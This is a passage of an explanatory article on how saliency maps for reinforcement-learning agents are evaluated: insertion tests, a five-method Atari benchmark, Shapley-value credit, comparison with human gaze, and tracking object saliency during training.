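|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 10 | – | 10 |
| 1 | Ball | 4 | Score display | 9 |
| 2 | Paddle | 1 | Bricks | 9 |
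| 3 | Bricks | 0 | Paddle | 5 |
| 4 | Score display | 0 | Ball | 0 |

Plotting the scores and joining the points gives a curve for each map. The average height of the curve is 2.5 for Map A and 7 for Map B, so Map A does better.

The insertion test starts with everything removed and restores the most salient parts first, so a higher average score is better. Map A restores the ball and then the paddle, which raises the score from 0 to 5 and then to 9. The two maps rank the parts in opposite orders, so each map's insertion test is the other's deletion test in reverse. Map A averages 7 and Map B averages 2.5.

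Huber, Limmer and André used only the insertion test because they thought a deletion test would be too similar to the way perturbation methods create their maps.

### Five methods on four games

They trained one agent for each of four games using DQN, an algorithm that learns action values. They then compared five ways of making maps:

- Occlusion covers each small part of the screen with a square.
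- The blur method is that of Greydanus and colleagues.
- SARFA is the method from the chess experiment, here with black circles.
- RISE hides many random combinations of areas and scores a pixel by the chosen action's average value when that pixel is visible.
- LIME divides the screen into patches, deletes combinations of them and fits a simple model to the results. The researchers tried three ways of dividing the screen.

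The insertion test started from either a black screen or random noise and restored about 1.2 per cent of the pixels at each step. The researchers measured both the action value, divided by its original value, and the advantage, which is how much better the chosen action is than the agent's general prospects in that state.

The table gives the best method in each version of the test, with its average score. The score for random maps is in brackets.

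| Game | Action value, from black | Advantage, from black | Action value, from noise | Advantage, from noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | Occlusion 3.08 (0.53) | SARFA 1.70 (0.06) | RISE 1.10 (0.85) | RISE −0.01 (−0.22) |
| Breakout | LIME 7.48 (2.13) | LIME 0.71 (0.07) | LIME −0.48 (−2.21) | RISE 0.85 (−0.76) |
| Frostbite | Occlusion 5.65 (0.51) | SARFA 1.22 (0.16) | RISE 0.92 (0.88) | Blur 0.38 (0.40) |
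| Space Invaders | LIME 1.11 (0.56) | SARFA 0.59 (0.13) | RISE −0.39 (−1.10) | LIME 0.87 (0.89) |

The ranking of methods depends on the test. No method scored best in all 16 comparisons, and in two of them every method scored below random maps. The blur method beat random maps in all eight comparisons that started from black, but in only three of the eight that started from noise.

Even the colour of the covering square affected occlusion's scores. With black squares, occlusion scored 3.08 for the Ms. Pac-Man agent's action value when the test started from black, and 0.54 when it started from noise. With grey squares, the scores were 0.32 and 2.98. The agent was the same, so the test was partly measuring whether occlusion altered the screen in a similar way to the test itself.

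The choice of output also changed the ranking of the methods. SARFA generally did best on the advantage with a black start, while occlusion or LIME did best on the action value. None of the SARFA maps the researchers examined highlighted the game score, but the other methods' maps regularly did. The score can help an agent estimate how well the game is going without helping it choose a move.

The researchers tuned each method to do well on the insertion test but accepted only settings that took at most three seconds per map. This limit lowered SARFA's tuning score from 7.03 to 1.46 and the blur method's from 3.08 to 0.94, while one version of LIME fell only from 6.24 to 4.23. The methods might therefore rank differently with more time per map.

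Treating higher scores as better is also a problem. The researchers divided each action value by that of the original frame, so every curve for the action value ends at 1. An average of 7.48 appears to mean that the Breakout agent valued partly restored screens several times as highly as the original. Restoring information should bring the agent's estimate closer to the original value rather than far above it, so it is strange to reward a map for this.

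### Action, value or performance

The benchmark's two outputs raise the question of what a saliency map should measure. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) distinguishes between an agent's behaviour, the outcome of that behaviour, and predictions of that outcome. The paper extends *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023).

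Their example is a self-driving car that follows the arrows on road signs and ignores the distances. At the first junction, the arrow points right, but the left route is equally long, so the arrow affects which way the car turns but not how far it travels. The distance on the sign affects neither, though it would help someone predict the length of the journey.

At the second junction, the arrow points left, and turning right takes the car off the map. The car loses 1 point for each turn and gains 10 for arriving. With the arrow, the car gets 9 points from there. Without it, the car turns at random and gets either 9 or −1, for an average of 4. The arrow is worth 5 points at this junction, although it was worth nothing at the first one.

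An actor's saliency map relates features to the agent's behaviour, and a critic's map relates them to a prediction of future reward. An action value involves both behaviour and prediction, because the agent uses this prediction to choose its action. Neither the actor's map nor the critic's shows how much a feature contributes to the reward the agent actually earns. To measure that, researchers have to test the agent without the feature, as they did when they changed the score display in Amidar.

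Beechey and colleagues divide credit with Shapley values, which come from game theory. For two features, the credit for the first is

$$\phi_1=\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\left(v(1,2)-v(2)\right)+\left(v(1)-v(\text{none})\right)\right]$$

Here $v$ is the quantity being explained when the agent receives only the features in brackets. With more features, each feature's credit is the difference it makes, averaged over every order in which the agent could receive the features. The credits always add up to the total effect, and a feature that never makes a difference gets zero.

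When two chess knights guard the same square, methods that remove one piece at a time overlook them, because the remaining knight still guards the square. Shapley values credit both. If the tactic is worth 1 with at least one knight and 0 with neither, each knight gets a value of 1/2.

The number of feature combinations doubles with every added feature. Ten objects have 1,024 combinations, and a coarse grid of 100 squares has more than 10³⁰. Researchers therefore need shortcuts for images, and *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) is a recent paper on the subject. Even with exact Shapley values, researchers must still work out what an agent would do if it didn't know a feature.

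### Screens the agent never saw in training

The objection to blurring applies even more strongly to deleting half a screen. A fall in the action's score may just mean that the network responds erratically to strange pictures. The benchmark suggests this is a real problem, since some agents gave completely altered screens large negative values and some valued them more highly than the original frame.

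Black is close to the background colour in most Atari games, so painting over one ghost in a maze can reasonably be treated as removing it. This reasoning doesn't hold when the screen is almost entirely black, so the first few steps of a deletion test are easier to trust than the last ones. An insertion test has its strangest screens at the start, when it restores the pixels that the map ranks highest.

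Another reply is to fill the deleted areas in several ways and see whether the results agree, which is why Huber, Limmer and André used both black and noise. This check is useful, but their results often disagreed, and neither fill was obviously the right one. Training an agent to handle a special "missing" value would make the altered inputs familiar, but would also produce a different agent from the one the researchers wanted to explain.

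Beechey and colleagues avoid impossible inputs by averaging over situations that the agent actually encounters. To hide the arrow at the first junction, they average the car's actions over every sign that shows 10 miles. Only one sign on this route does, and the car always turns right there, so hiding the arrow changes nothing. Hiding the distance also changes nothing. Hiding both lowers the probability of turning right from 1 to 0.5, so the formula gives each feature a credit of 0.25, even if the car never uses the distance.

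The alternative fills in the hidden feature without regard to the visible one. The arrow then gets the full 0.5 and the distance gets zero. But this requires asking what the car would do at a sign with a left arrow and 10 miles, and no such sign exists on its route. Beechey and colleagues prefer the first approach because they think the response to an impossible state can't be interpreted. They acknowledge that the choice depends on what the user wants to know.

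The choice would matter a great deal in Pong, where the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle are almost perfectly correlated. Averaging over real situations would give the two nearly equal credit, whichever one the network used. Someone checking whether the network relies on a shortcut would learn more from separating them, even though this produces unfamiliar screens. Freezing the opponent, as in the changed version of Pong, separates them and largely avoids unfamiliar screens.

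### Comparing maps with human gaze

Researchers can also compare saliency maps with where people look. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, used eye-tracking recordings of expert players who had enough time to look carefully at each frame. Their agents often reached situations that the experts didn't, so the researchers trained a network to predict where an expert would look. They compared these predictions with blur maps of agents trained with PPO, using 100 frames from each of six games.

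The average correlation between the maps and predicted gaze rose from 0.170 before training to 0.320 after it. During training, similarity to human gaze correlated strongly with the agents' scores, at 0.813 on average, but two things that both increase during training will correlate even if neither affects the other. The researchers also compared agents trained with other algorithms and found a correlation of 0.631 between final score and similarity to gaze, which is better evidence that stronger agents have more human-like maps.

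However, like the chess experts' marks, human gaze can't show that a map is faithful to the network. Before training, the networks already had more than half of their final similarity to human gaze. Guo and colleagues explain that untrained networks respond to conspicuous features, which people also tend to look at.

A saliency map can differ from human gaze and still be accurate. Some Breakout agents gave distant rewards almost as much weight as immediate ones, and their maps highlighted the number of remaining lives. People rarely look at that number because they can remember it, but it may well have affected the agents. An accurate map of the overfit Breakout agent should also highlight the hint pixels, which a person would have no reason to watch. Choosing the saliency method whose maps best match human gaze would favour methods that miss such cues.

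Comparing saliency maps with human gaze may still help researchers find cases worth investigating. In Ms. Pac-Man, the maps were more similar to human gaze than usual just before the agent lost a life. Guo and colleagues suggest that the agent had attended to the right objects but chosen the wrong move. This explanation is plausible, but it assumes that the maps were accurate. Guo and colleagues recommend testing such explanations by changing the game.

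### Following saliency through training

Beylier and colleagues (2025) combine several of these checks. They add up the saliency of all the pixels in each object and track each object's share during training. They use the same 50 frames throughout, so any change in the shares must come from the network's weights. This has a similar purpose to the randomisation test, but it compares the network at different stages of learning.

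The researchers trained ten agents with each of four algorithms. In Breakout, the share of saliency on the ball and paddle increased early in training, before the scores improved noticeably. The algorithms then diverged in the share of saliency on the bricks, which ended at about 60 per cent for DQN and the related QR-DQN, compared with about 20 per cent for A2C and PPO.

The researchers then changed the colour of the bricks and measured the effect on performance:

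$$\Delta r=\frac{r_{\text{changed}}-r_{\text{normal}}}{r_{\text{normal}}}$$

For example, if an agent's average score fell from 400 to 20, $\Delta r$ would be −0.95. The DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their points at some stages of training, while the A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Changing the colours of the score display and the wall above the bricks had little effect on any of the agents.

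This is good evidence that the maps had identified something important. The control change affected a similar number of pixels, so the agents weren't just reacting to any unfamiliar picture. The main patterns also appeared with gradients, smoothed gradients and the blur method. But the test covered only one game and compared four algorithms that differ in many ways. It would be more convincing if differences in saliency on the bricks among agents trained with the same algorithm predicted how badly each one did.

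A second experiment used versions of Pong with two balls. In one version, only the first ball earned or lost points. In the other, hitting the second ball with the paddle also earned a reward. The researchers put each agent in 100 situations where it could go for either ball but not both. Agents usually chose the ball with more saliency, and swapping the colours made no difference.

Much of this could have been predicted from the rewards alone. The more interesting result is that agents sometimes went for the second ball when it was worthless, and their maps had still given it some saliency. The agents' scores alone would not show that the second ball was distracting them.

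The evidence is weaker in a third experiment, with a simulated arm that had to press buttons. The agents relied heavily on information about the arm's position, and Beylier and colleagues suspected that the agents had memorised where the buttons were. New agents trained with moving buttons had more saliency on the buttons. But these agents performed much worse, averaging −4.5 compared with 76.4, so the difference in saliency could partly reflect how well they had learned the task. The researchers don't report moving the buttons for the original agents, which would have directly tested whether those agents had memorised the positions.

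Adding up saliency by object requires researchers to decide in advance what counts as an object, and the totals can't show whether an agent uses the distance between two objects or the speed of one.
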